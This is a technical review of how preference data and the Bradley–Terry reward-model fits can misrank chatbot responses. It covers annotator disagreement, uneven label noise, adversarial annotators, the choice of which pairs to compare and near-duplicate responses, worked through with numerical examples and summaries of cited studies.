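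The calibrated method replaces each possible value of the cut-off estimate with a corrected value from a table. A computer chooses the corrected values in advance so that, whatever a user's true gap, the average result is within a set tolerance of it. The corrected values may lie outside the range from −1 to 1, which removes the bias from trimming. The experimenter has to choose the tolerance before seeing the data, and so has to guess the smallest gap that matters.

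The randomised method, which Aiyer and Shao call Russian roulette after a technique from the early days of computer simulation, doesn't put every question to every user. For each context it draws a random number of comparisons K, up to a maximum of d, with

P(K ≥ k) = ρ^(k−1) / k,

where ρ is a constant between σ(β) and 1. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(1/β) × Σ (A_k − B_k) / (k × P(K ≥ k)), summed from k = 1 to K.

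A_k is 1 if the model wins all of the first k comparisons and 0 otherwise, and B_k is the same for the reference model. The average of A_k − B_k is p^k − (1 − p)^k, the quantity in the harmonic sum. Few contexts reach the later terms, but dividing by P(K ≥ k) compensates by giving those that do more weight, so the estimate has the same average as the harmonic method with d answers. In the experiments, where β = 1 and ρ is about 0.87, 57% of users would answer only once, and the average number of answers per user stays below 2.4 however high the maximum is.

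This makes the estimate for each user noisier. Choosing the maximum also requires some idea of the smallest gap. Aiyer and Shao describe a version with no maximum that avoids this, but it needs more than 3.7 answers per user on average for β = 1, and a few users would have to answer a very long series of questions.

### Results for synthetic users and Arena votes

In the synthetic experiment, five models have average utilities of 0.8, 0.65, (1 + Δ)/2, (1 − Δ)/2 and 0.2, so the third and fourth differ by the small gap Δ. At h = 0, all users agree. At h = 1, about a third prefer model 3 to model 4 by 1 unit, and the rest prefer model 4 by 0.49. The experimenters choose the exact proportions so that the average utilities stay the same at every value of h.

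The other experiment starts from real votes on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots on their own prompts. The experimenters sorted the prompts into 30 clusters and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes in each. From these scores they planted utilities for five language models that vary between clusters, with the models' average utilities spaced 0.005 apart from 0.490 to 0.510. They then moved gradually from the clusters' real shares of the prompts to a hard set of shares that a computer chose to make simple averaging fail. The hard shares leave every model's average utility unchanged and differ from the real ones by at most a factor of five.

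For each method, the table gives the smallest number of answers per context, from a fixed list of values, at which the expected scores were in the right order.

| Population | Smallest gap | Simple averaging | Calibrated | Harmonic | Randomised, maximum | Randomised, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, h up to 0.7 | 0.015 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic, h = 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.015 | 384 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 1.84 |
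| Synthetic, h = 1 | 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 1.84 |
| Synthetic, h = 1 | 0.005 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2.14 |
| Synthetic, h = 1 | 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 2.24 |
| Arena, real shares to 80% of the way | 0.005 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Arena, 90% of the way to hard shares | 0.005 | 96 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1.84 |

The last row's figures also hold for the fully hard shares. When the gap halves, simple averaging needs roughly four times as many answers, as the theory predicts, while the other methods need only a few more. The calibrated method needs at least 12 answers even when everyone agrees, because the experimenters required its table to work for every possible population.

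The search stopped at the first success, so an entry of 1 for simple averaging does not mean that more answers would also work. For example, at h = 1 with a gap of 0.03, simple averaging ranks models 3 and 4 correctly with one answer per user but reverses them with four.

With the real mix of Arena prompts, one answer per context was enough for every method except the calibrated one. The reversal appeared only when the experimenters shifted the mix most of the way towards the hard set. This suggests differences between types of prompt rarely reverse such a ranking. The test is weaker evidence about differences between people, because each cluster's scores pool the votes of everyone who asked that kind of question.

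The table also assumes unlimited contexts. In the simulations described earlier, which used the hard Arena shares and up to 32 answers per context, the randomised method recovered the full ranking in only 9% of runs with 100,000 contexts, compared with 60% for the harmonic method. But the randomised method used only about 230,000 answers, while the harmonic method used 3.2 million. With a million contexts, the randomised method used about 2.3 million answers and succeeded in 64% of runs. The two methods are therefore about equally efficient per answer in this setting, and which is cheaper depends on whether finding a new user costs more than questioning the same one again.

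### When repeated answers mislead

All these results assume that β is the same for everyone. Repeats don't separate strong preferences from reliable choices. If the minority in the divided population preferred B by only 1 unit but chose 3.56 times as reliably, their answers would look the same no matter how many we collected, yet the average gap would be +0.4 instead of −0.37. An error in a β that everyone shares does less harm, because the harmonic method only divides by β, so the error rescales its estimates without changing their order.

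The number of extra answers needed also depends on β, which is higher when users are more decisive. Halving the harmonic method's worst-case bias takes two extra answers at β = 1, the value used in the experiments, but would take about 100 at β = 5. In the theory, this dependence appears only in a constant. Without an upper limit on utilities, no fixed number of answers would be enough, because a tiny group with an extreme preference could change the average while hardly affecting the data.

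Independence is the hardest assumption to meet with human annotators. The methods treat each repeat as a fresh draw, but an annotator may remember the previous answer. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a user's answers to a repeated pair can be perfectly correlated. If annotators always copy their first answer, the uniform and divided populations become indistinguishable again. Partial copying can be worse, because it can make a uniform population look divided. If people in the uniform population copied their first answer 42% of the time, their pairs of answers would match the divided population's figures in the earlier table.

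Repeat tests with real annotators have found different levels of consistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals on a five-point scale. The annotators might have remembered their ratings or formed the same judgment twice, and similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, people preferred the same response only 68% of the time.

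In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found much less stable answers in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers looked specifically for inconsistent cases, so the example doesn't show how common such swings are. They argue that inconsistency is often systematic, because wording, context or the order of the options can push a person's answers in one direction. Repeating a question under the same conditions would then reproduce the push, and averaging the answers wouldn't remove it. Changing the conditions, however, may change what the question measures. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people both to rate and to rank the same four chatbots, and the two answers agreed on the favourite 68.8% of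 the time.

### The cost of repeats

Current datasets contain few repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their theory requires the same person to judge the same two models on the same task more than once, which would rarely happen even among those votes. The randomised method's simulation used 2.3 million answers, nearly ten times the number of votes in that dataset, and produced the right ranking in only about two runs out of three. The test was demanding, however, because neighbouring models differed by just 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

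A developer who only wants to know whether strong disagreement might be distorting the ranking needs far less data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items to check the annotations. In the earlier example, two answers from each of 200 people were enough to distinguish the uniform population from the divided one, as long as people did not copy their first answers. Spacing out the repeats and mixing them with other items would make copying less likely, although a longer delay also gives people more time to change their minds.

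## When does label noise reverse a ranking, and when does it only blur it?

An annotator who compares the same two responses twice and gives different answers may have almost no preference between them, or may have made a mistake one of the times. Such mistakes are label noise, and they can occur even when all annotators want the same thing. Label noise can reverse a ranking if mistakes are more common for some responses than for others. If mistakes are equally likely on every pair, the ranking is harder to recover but its order doesn't change.

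### Equal noise keeps the order

Suppose every recorded label has the same probability ε of being flipped. If response a beats response c with probability p(a, c) before the flips, the probability afterwards is

p′(a, c) = (1 − ε) p(a, c) + ε (1 − p(a, c)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) p(a, c).

A Borda score B(a) is the average of these probabilities over a's rivals, so it changes in the same way:

B′(a) − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(B(a) − ½).

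Flipping therefore moves every Borda score towards one half by the same proportion. If ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive and the order stays the same. Under uniform pair sampling the fitted order is the Borda order, so with unlimited data the flips cannot reverse any pair. This holds for any choice rule. The flips also don't undo a reversal that heterogeneity has already caused.

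With limited data, the smaller differences are harder to detect. For nearly even pairs, reaching the same reliability takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 1.6 times at 10% flips, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The table shows the share of runs that reverse B and C, whose utilities differ by 0.2, when flips are added to the earlier four-response simulation with identical annotators (h = 0).

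| Labels flipped | 600 comparisons | 6,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 15% | 0.05% | Under 0.01% |
| 30% | 31% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 40% | 40% | 21% | 0.6% |

Noise can also hide a systematic reversal. At h = 1, where disagreement puts B and C in the wrong order, they come out reversed in 92% of runs with 6,000 clean comparisons, but in only 70% when 30% of the labels are flipped. An experimenter who tested only this sample size might conclude that noise had improved the ranking.

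*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that counting wins works well even when no standard choice rule fits the data, and that no other method can reduce the number of comparisons needed by more than a constant factor. In scaling experiments by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry rule differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend was the same as without noise, but the fit was slightly less tight. They suspect that the noise needs more comparisons to average out.

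The proof assumes uniform pair sampling because the ordinary loss requires it. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that some other losses don't need this condition. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K, where z is the chosen response's lead in score. Flipping a label turns ℓ(z) into K − ℓ(z), so with a flip rate of ε, an average loss of L becomes εK + (1 − 2ε)L. The reward model with the lowest loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest loss on noisy ones, regardless of which pairs the annotators compare or how limited the model is. The sign estimator's smooth loss is symmetric, with K = 1, but the Bradley–Terry loss is not.

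Nishimori and colleagues also prove that if the scores keep the true order, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty raises the language model's expected true reward. The improvement is smaller when noise has shrunk the scores, unless the developer reduces the penalty.

### Uneven noise can reverse it

Suppose all annotators value responses A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0 and choose by the Bradley–Terry rule. Suppose also that a fault flips the labels on 40% of the comparisons that involve A and on none of the others.

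| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 59.9% | 52.0% |
| A beats C | 73.1% | 54.6% |
| B beats C | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Borda score of A | 0.665 | 0.533 |
| Borda score of B | 0.523 | 0.563 |
| Borda score of C | 0.312 | 0.404 |

A still wins both of its pairings, but B now has the highest Borda score. The fitted scores are 0.35 for A, 0.43 for B and 0 for C, and more data will not change their order. B benefits because its wins over C are recorded correctly, while many of A's wins over C are not. B overtakes A once the flip rate on A's comparisons exceeds about 33%.

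The faulty labels make up 27% of all labels. The same number of flips spread evenly over the three pairs would leave A in first place, so a dataset's overall error rate does not show whether noise has reversed its ranking. Noise like this could arise if A were a technical answer that annotators often misread. The sign estimator would still rank the three responses correctly, because it follows the majority on each pair and the noise has not changed any majority.

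*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes a more damaging pattern of label errors for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a second set of weights lies at an angle of 30° to the true weights, and feature differences point equally in all directions, the two sets disagree on one comparison in six. Flipping the labels on exactly those comparisons makes them look like clean labels for the second set, apart from random errors on close pairs. A reward model fitted to these labels then reverses about 17% of pairs, and the mistake can't be detected from the labels alone.

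Their simulations compare random label flips with flips that depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the ordinary fit was 22° from the true weights with random flips and 34° with feature-dependent ones. Fits to the corrected labels were about 9° off in both cases, so the flips account for more than half of each error. Both kinds of flips make the direction of the weights harder to estimate, and feature-dependent flips also bias it.

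Luo and colleagues propose giving each label a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. The method lowers the weights of labels that disagree strongly with the fitted model. With random flips, this cut the relative error in the fitted utility weights from 0.63 to 0.38, but the angle between the fitted and true utility vectors hardly changed (21.9° to 21.7°). The method had mostly corrected the fitted vector's length, which does not affect the ranking. With feature-dependent flips, the angle fell only from 34° to 32°. The method worked better when only obvious comparisons were flipped, reducing the angle from 8.6° to 5.3°. Fitting to corrected labels gave 4.5°.

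With one label per comparison, even a method that knows the true utilities can't always tell flipped labels from sound ones. Luo and colleagues show that if each label is equally likely to be sound or flipped, the lowest possible error rate is 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the utility gap. This is 5% for a gap of 3, 27% for a gap of 1 and 45% for a gap of 0.2. Flips are therefore hardest to detect on pairs with similar utilities, which are also the pairs whose order is easiest to change.

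Shuffling the responses makes some uneven noise even. If each response is equally likely to appear on either side, an annotator who always picks the one on the left is no different from one who guesses. Nishimori and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the error rate depends on which side the better response is on. Their example of such noise is an annotator who always favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's, but shuffling does not fix that case. The errors occur only where GPT-3.5's answer is better, so they depend on which model wrote the answer, not on its position.

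### Simulated teachers with human-like faults

B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, supplied the standard set of faults for simulated annotators. Its teachers compare two short clips of a simulated robot. Let r_t(x) be the reward at step t of clip x, H the number of steps and R(x) the clip's total reward. For clips x and y, the teacher follows four rules in order:

1. Skip the question if R(x) and R(y) are both below a threshold δ_skip.
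2. Call it a tie, with a label of one half for each clip, if |R(x) − R(y)| is below δ_equal.
3. Otherwise choose x with probability σ(β Σ γ^(H−t) [r_t(x) − r_t(y)]), summed over the steps.
4. Flip the resulting choice with probability ε.

The constant β sets how reliably the teacher's choices follow rewards. A γ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted by giving more weight to the end of the clip. The perfect teacher has infinite β, γ = 1 and no skips, ties or mistakes. Lee and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, for example to β = 1, γ = 0.9 or ε = 0.1.

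The flips in rule 4 are equal noise, so under uniform sampling they only blur a ranking. Ties remove information about close pairs, and skips remove information about poor clips, but neither favours the worse clip. Short-sightedness can reverse a pair every time. Suppose two clips each last 50 steps. Clip x earns 1 per step for only the first 25, and clip y earns 0.5 per step for only the last 25. The totals are 25 and 12.5, but with γ = 0.9 the weighted totals are 0.67 and 4.64. A teacher with an infinite β would always choose y, the worse clip.

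Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on four robot tasks and measured the reward that the trained robots earned. Both algorithms often did poorly when the teacher chose randomly or mislabelled 10% of comparisons. On a hard walking task, letting the teacher declare ties or skip comparisons sometimes gave better results than perfect labels. Flipping all labels with equal probability does not favour worse clips, so the limited number of labels is a likely reason for the poor results. But the algorithms picked clips on which their reward models disagreed, so the proof for uniform sampling does not strictly apply.

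Later benchmarks combine or generalise these faults. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five to every question, which may be more realistic but makes it impossible to tell which fault caused a given error. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the constant ε with a function N(x, y) that depends on the two clips. The probability of recording x as better is then

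T(x beats y) × (1 − N(x, y)) + T(y beats x) × N(x, y),

where T is the choice of a teacher who makes no mistakes. B-Pref's mistakes correspond to a constant N. The example with responses A, B and C sets N to 0.4 for pairs that include A and to 0 for the rest.

### Swapping labels in a real dataset

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) added label noise to HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired chatbot responses, by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training pairs. Wu left the 8,552 test pairs unaltered. The experiment used two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

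The main measure was the reward margin, which is how much higher the chosen test response scored than the rejected one, on average. Wu estimates that the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's figure is about what equal noise should produce. For a flexible model with unlimited data, swapping 25% of labels halves a very small score gap, and swapping 15% halves a gap of 3. No gap should keep more than half its size beyond 25%, so Gemma's figure probably reflects how the model trained or the curve fitted to five swap rates. Wu suggests that larger models may resist noise better, but the two models also differ in architecture and training settings.

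DeBERTa's accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. Wu presents the small drops up to 30% as a failure of the accuracy measure, but equal noise should change the order of few pairs, so the proof also predicts small drops.

The drop in accuracy understates how many preferences changed, however. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa's preferred response changed on 11.3% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so the model must have moved away from the human label on about 6.1% of pairs and towards it on about 5.2%. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the swaps, because two networks trained on the same labels can also disagree on close pairs.

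When half the labels are swapped, they contain no information about quality, yet longer responses still tended to score higher. *PaTaRM* (2025) also found that an ordinary reward model fell to chance at 50%. Its own method did better, but that advantage could only have come from what the model had learned before training on the noisy labels.

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed 40% of DeBERTa's preferences, close to the 44% changed by swapping half the labels at random. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins changed only 23%. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do the most damage.

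A simple planted model predicts the opposite. Suppose utility depends on one feature and the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The 30% of pairs with the largest differences then carry more than half the weight that determines the direction of the fit. Swapping their labels would therefore reverse the entire ranking, while swapping the labels of the 30% with the smallest differences would change almost nothing. Real responses have many features, and the result may also depend on how the margins were measured. Repeating the experiment with planted utilities could help explain the conflict, because the experimenter would know every difference in utility.

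To see how the swaps affect best-of-n selection, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the response it scored highest. The clean reward model was also the gold model. Selection by the clean model raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the swap rate rose, and at 50% selection was no better than a random pick. Even at 50%, the noisy models' own scores kept rising with n, so a developer watching only those scores would see steady improvement. The comparison favours clean proxies because the gold model came from the same clean labels, and it doesn't show whether people would notice the difference.

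Equal noise can also do harm when there is no separate reward model. Luo and colleagues trained language models directly on 19,852 preferences. A model trained with 30% of the labels flipped at random won only 34.5% of comparisons, judged by a reward model, against one trained the same way on the original labels. Their weighting method raised this to 55.1%, although it identified only about 30% of the flips and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the sound labels. The method also won 52.8% with no added flips, so some of its advantage must have another source, such as errors already in the data.

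### Unreliable and adversarial annotators

Noise is often uneven because annotators are. Two common models estimate each annotator's reliability together with the scores. If d is the score of the first response minus that of the second, the probability that annotator s picks the first is

q_s σ(d) + (1 − q_s) σ(−d) in one model, and σ(β_s d) in the other.

In the first model, Crowd-BT, the annotator makes a Bradley–Terry choice and then reverses it with probability 1 − q_s. A guesser has q_s = ½, and an adversary, who tends to pick the worse response, has q_s < ½. The second is the model of Shejole and colleagues described earlier, with β_s as the annotator's reliability.

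Under Crowd-BT, unreliable annotators do not necessarily reverse a ranking. If every annotator is equally likely to judge any pair, the pooled labels have a single flip rate, the average of 1 − q_s across annotators. An ordinary fit keeps the order as long as that average is below one half. The order can reverse when poor annotators judge some responses more than others. In the three-response example, suppose one group handled all of A's comparisons and another group compared B with C. If we fit the second model with one reliability per group and fix the second group's at 1, the first group's reliability comes out at 0.18. The scores become 1.05, 0.6 and 0, close to the planted values and in the right order.

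Under the second model, an ordinary fit may reverse a ranking even when most annotators are honest. If three annotators have β = 0.25 and one has β = −1, the better of two responses that differ by 1 unit of utility wins only 48.9% of comparisons. The adversary outweighs the three honest annotators because its labels are more consistent than theirs.

Shejole and colleagues tested both models, along with simpler methods, on 100 items and 500 simulated workers, using between 2,000 and 100,000 comparisons. In one set of experiments, they spread the workers' reliabilities evenly from −1 to 1. Methods that ignored reliability did poorly however much data they had, while those that estimated it did well. This test is very hard for the simpler methods because workers with reliabilities β and −β cancel out exactly, so the votes on every pair are expected to split evenly.

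When reliabilities ran from 0 to 1 instead, so that no worker was adversarial, which methods ranked better depended on the amount of data. At 2,000 comparisons, or four per worker, the simpler methods were more accurate because the others had 500 extra quantities to estimate. With dense data, estimating reliability gave better rankings. The gain can still be small when workers are careful. On 250,249 real judgments of which of two people looked older, estimating reliability raised pairwise accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%, but the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions. After Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the ordinary fit became much worse, while their method remained among the best.

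Estimating reliability also creates a new way to fail. In the second model, the data depend only on the product β_s d. Reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves each product unchanged:

σ(β_s d) = σ((−β_s)(−d)).

The reversed solution fits the labels equally well, but it treats the honest annotators as adversaries and inverts every pair in the ranking. Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity if each q_s becomes 1 − q_s, and more data cannot resolve it.

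In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) show how the starting point of training determines which solution a program finds. They prove that if annotators' comparisons overlap enough and the largest reliability is fixed at a size of 1, the scores are determined except for a possible reversal and an added constant. They also simulated four annotators who each labelled 256 separate pairs. They counted a run as correct if the fitted scores had a correlation above 0.5 with the planted ones. Each entry in the table covers 200 runs.

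| Annotators | Correct when scores start at zero | Correct when scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

When all scores start at zero and all annotators start with equal trust, the first step of training is an ordinary pooled fit. The majority sets the direction of that step, and later steps increase trust in the annotators who agree with it. Large random starting scores favour some annotators before the program has used any labels. With ten annotators and a zero start, about 99% of runs were correct when reliable annotators outnumbered adversaries, but results were close to chance when the numbers were equal. The reliable and adversarial annotators in these tests were equally consistent, so the results don't cover cases like the one above, in which a single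 consistent adversary outweighs three honest but erratic annotators.

The ambiguity also complicates the results of Shejole and colleagues. When reliabilities are spread evenly around zero, the labels cannot show which direction is right unless honest workers happen to be in the majority. Yet their method did well, and on the real age judgments it performed identically whether all reliabilities started at a positive value or at the negative of that value. By the symmetry, a negative start should lead to the reversed ranking, so something other than the labels may have fixed the direction before scoring. In a planted-utility simulation, the experimenter should not use the planted ranking to fix the direction, because a developer would not have it. A fairer substitute is a few test questions with known answers, which the original Crowd-BT method used to set its starting reliabilities.

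## How does the choice of pairs to compare change the ranking?

How often annotators compare each pair of responses can change the fitted order, even with unlimited error-free labels. Several earlier results, including the theorem that the fitted order follows the Borda score, assume that annotators compare every pair equally often. Developers rarely collect data that way. They may compare each new answer with one fixed reference answer, or concentrate on responses that look close.

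### Frequent pairs count for more

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus

Σ w(x, y) × D(p(x, y), σ(r(x) − r(y))),

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here w(x, y) and p(x, y) are the comparison shares and choice probabilities from the direct solution described earlier, and r is the fitted score. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the predicted probability is correct and grows as the prediction gets worse. A set of scores that predicts every probability correctly has the lowest loss, however often each pair is compared. If no such set exists, the fitted scores will be wrong on some pairs, with larger errors on the pairs that are rarely compared.

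The invented population below has no such set of scores. Each annotator always picks the response they value more.

| Annotators | Ranking | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 20% | B, A, C | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | C, A, B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Response A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 80%, and A beats C in 60%. To match the first two figures, A would need to score 0.41 above B, and B would need to score 1.39 above C. But with those scores, A should beat C in 86% of comparisons, not 60%.

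The next table gives the fitted scores with unlimited data when annotators compare A with C as often as B with C. C's score is set to zero.

| A–B comparisons for each A–C comparison | Score of A | Score of B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 1.39 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.96 | B |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Tie |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.73 | A |

A wins 60% of its comparisons against either rival, so its overall win rate doesn't depend on which pairs are compared. B wins 80% against C but only 40% against A, so its overall win rate rises the more often it is compared with C. A has the highest average utility, so the first two rows of the table, where B ranks first, are ranking reversals. Picking B instead of A lowers average utility by 0.12.

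In the first row, annotators compare A and B only with C, much as they would if C were a fixed reference answer. The fit implies that A beats B in 27% of comparisons, but A would actually win 60%. Testing on fresh pairs chosen the same way would not reveal the mistake, because the predictions for A against C and B against C are exactly right. The sign estimator, which follows the majority on each pair, would put A first as long as annotators sometimes compare A with B.

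Pukdee and colleagues checked their result on a synthetic population. No scores could reproduce its choice probabilities, but they knew which scores fit best. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the fitted scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted choice probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points for a population that followed the Bradley–Terry rule.

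How a developer produces the pairs can also determine the scores. Suppose a strong language model writes all the chosen responses and a weak one independently writes all the rejected ones. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits such data perfectly, with a score of log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models write that response. A response that the strong model writes 1% of the time and the weak model 2% of the time therefore scores −0.69, however good it is. If the developer instead makes each chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are no longer independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

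### Comparing neighbours in a chain

The ordinary procedure can lose only a limited amount of average utility when the experimenter draws the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that no such limit exists if the choice of one response can affect the choice of the other. Their proof uses a chain of responses in which each one usually beats the one before it but has a lower average utility. The table shows the first four responses in this chain, with three equally common types of annotator and β = 5.

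| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility | Wins against previous response | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – | 0.532 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% | 0.477 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% | 0.471 |

At each step, one type loses all its utility, and the other two each gain just under half that amount. The total falls, but the new response still wins most comparisons because the logistic curve compresses the large loss more than the two smaller gains.

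If annotators compare only neighbours in the chain, the fitted scores rise from response 1 to response 4, which reverses all six pairs. If they compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores follow the Borda scores in the last column, and all six pairs are ordered correctly. As the chain gets longer, the average utility of its last response approaches zero, yet comparing only neighbours still puts that response first.

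A developer who compares each chatbot version only with the previous one would produce a chain like this. Gölz and colleagues raise a related concern about Arena, which samples new and highly ranked models more often than others. They don't show that this has distorted Arena's ranking.

Independent draws can also put two responses in the wrong order if a third is much more common. Suppose, again with β = 5, that 97% of annotators value three responses at 0.2, 0 and 1, and 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. The first response has a higher average utility than the second (0.194 against 0.030) and wins 71% of their direct comparisons. But if the third response is 150 times as common as either of the others, nearly all their comparisons are against it. The second response wins 3.6% of these comparisons and the first wins 3.2%, so the fit ranks the second higher.

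This does no harm if the chatbot can learn to give the third response, the best of the three. However, the comparison data may come from a different source than the chatbot, and the chatbot may almost never write that response. The penalty for drifting from its original behaviour can then stop it from learning to give the third response, and training favours the second over the first. Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion defined earlier can grow exponentially with β.

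### Near-duplicate responses

Including many near-copies of a response has the same effect as making that response more common. Language models often produce near-copies, because several samples for the same prompt may differ in only a few words.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding a single copy of a response can change which response ranks first. In its example, there are three types of annotators, and all of them follow the Bradley–Terry rule.

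| Response | 40% of annotators | 30% | 30% | Average utility | Total win rate | Total with a second copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4.61 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.53 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 2.30 | 0 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 2.07 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The totals count a response as winning half its comparisons with itself. Response b beats c 64% of the time, while a beats c only 45% of the time, so adding another copy of c raises b's total more than a's. The fit then ranks b first, although nobody's preferences have changed and a still has the highest average utility. In the four-group population, adding a second copy of C has the same effect as using 0.5 A–B comparisons in the earlier table, so it breaks the tie in favour of B.

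Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point and give it a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. For example, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and its copy share the remaining 0.42.

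Near-copies provably have little effect on the scores under this method, provided that annotators value similar responses similarly and the data contain enough comparisons of every pair. The method can still reverse a pair for the same reasons as the ordinary fit, because the fitted order follows a weighted version of the Borda score. It also depends on a measure of similarity and on the boundaries of the space, both of which the developer must choose.

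To test the weighted method on text, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and act as three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The ordinary reward model scored answers about romance highest on average, but after the researchers added near-copies of some answers, it scored answers about art highest. The weighted method gave roughly the same scores with and without the copies. Because the annotators were prompted language models without planted utilities, the test shows that the ordinary ranking is unstable but not which version was correct. The researchers also caution that it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

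### Margin and connectivity

More data would not correct any of the reversals above. With limited data, the choice of pairs also affects how often chance puts two responses in the wrong order. Pukdee and colleagues identify two causes. One is the margin, their name for the utility gap between two responses. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs link all the responses. When the Bradley–Terry rule holds exactly, they prove that

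share of pairs in the right order ≥ (share of pairs with a gap of at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × λ)

for any positive k. The complexity term is larger for more flexible reward models and shrinks as the number of labels grows. Connectivity is λ. To calculate it, take two candidate sets of scores and measure how much they disagree about the compared pairs, relative to how much they disagree about the responses on which the developer will use the model. The value of λ is the smallest such ratio over all candidates. If it is close to zero, some very different rankings predict almost the same labels.

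Suppose ten responses have similar utilities and we can make 4,500 comparisons. One design compares all 45 pairs 100 times each. Another arranges the responses in a chain and compares the nine neighbouring pairs 500 times each. Both estimate the utility gap between neighbours with a standard error of about 0.09. For the gap between the two ends of the chain, the standard error is still 0.09 in the first design but 0.27 in the second, because there that gap is the sum of nine estimated gaps, each with its own error. If the ends differ by 0.3 in utility, the estimated ranking reverses them in about 0.04% of runs with the first design and 13% with the second.

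If the comparisons split the responses into groups with no links between them, the labels can't be used to rank one group against another. A footnote in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) gives the usual condition for avoiding this problem. However we divide the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that beats one in the other group at least once. The condition also rules out responses that always win or always lose, whose scores would be infinite. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) adds that estimates can still be unstable when the links are sparse.

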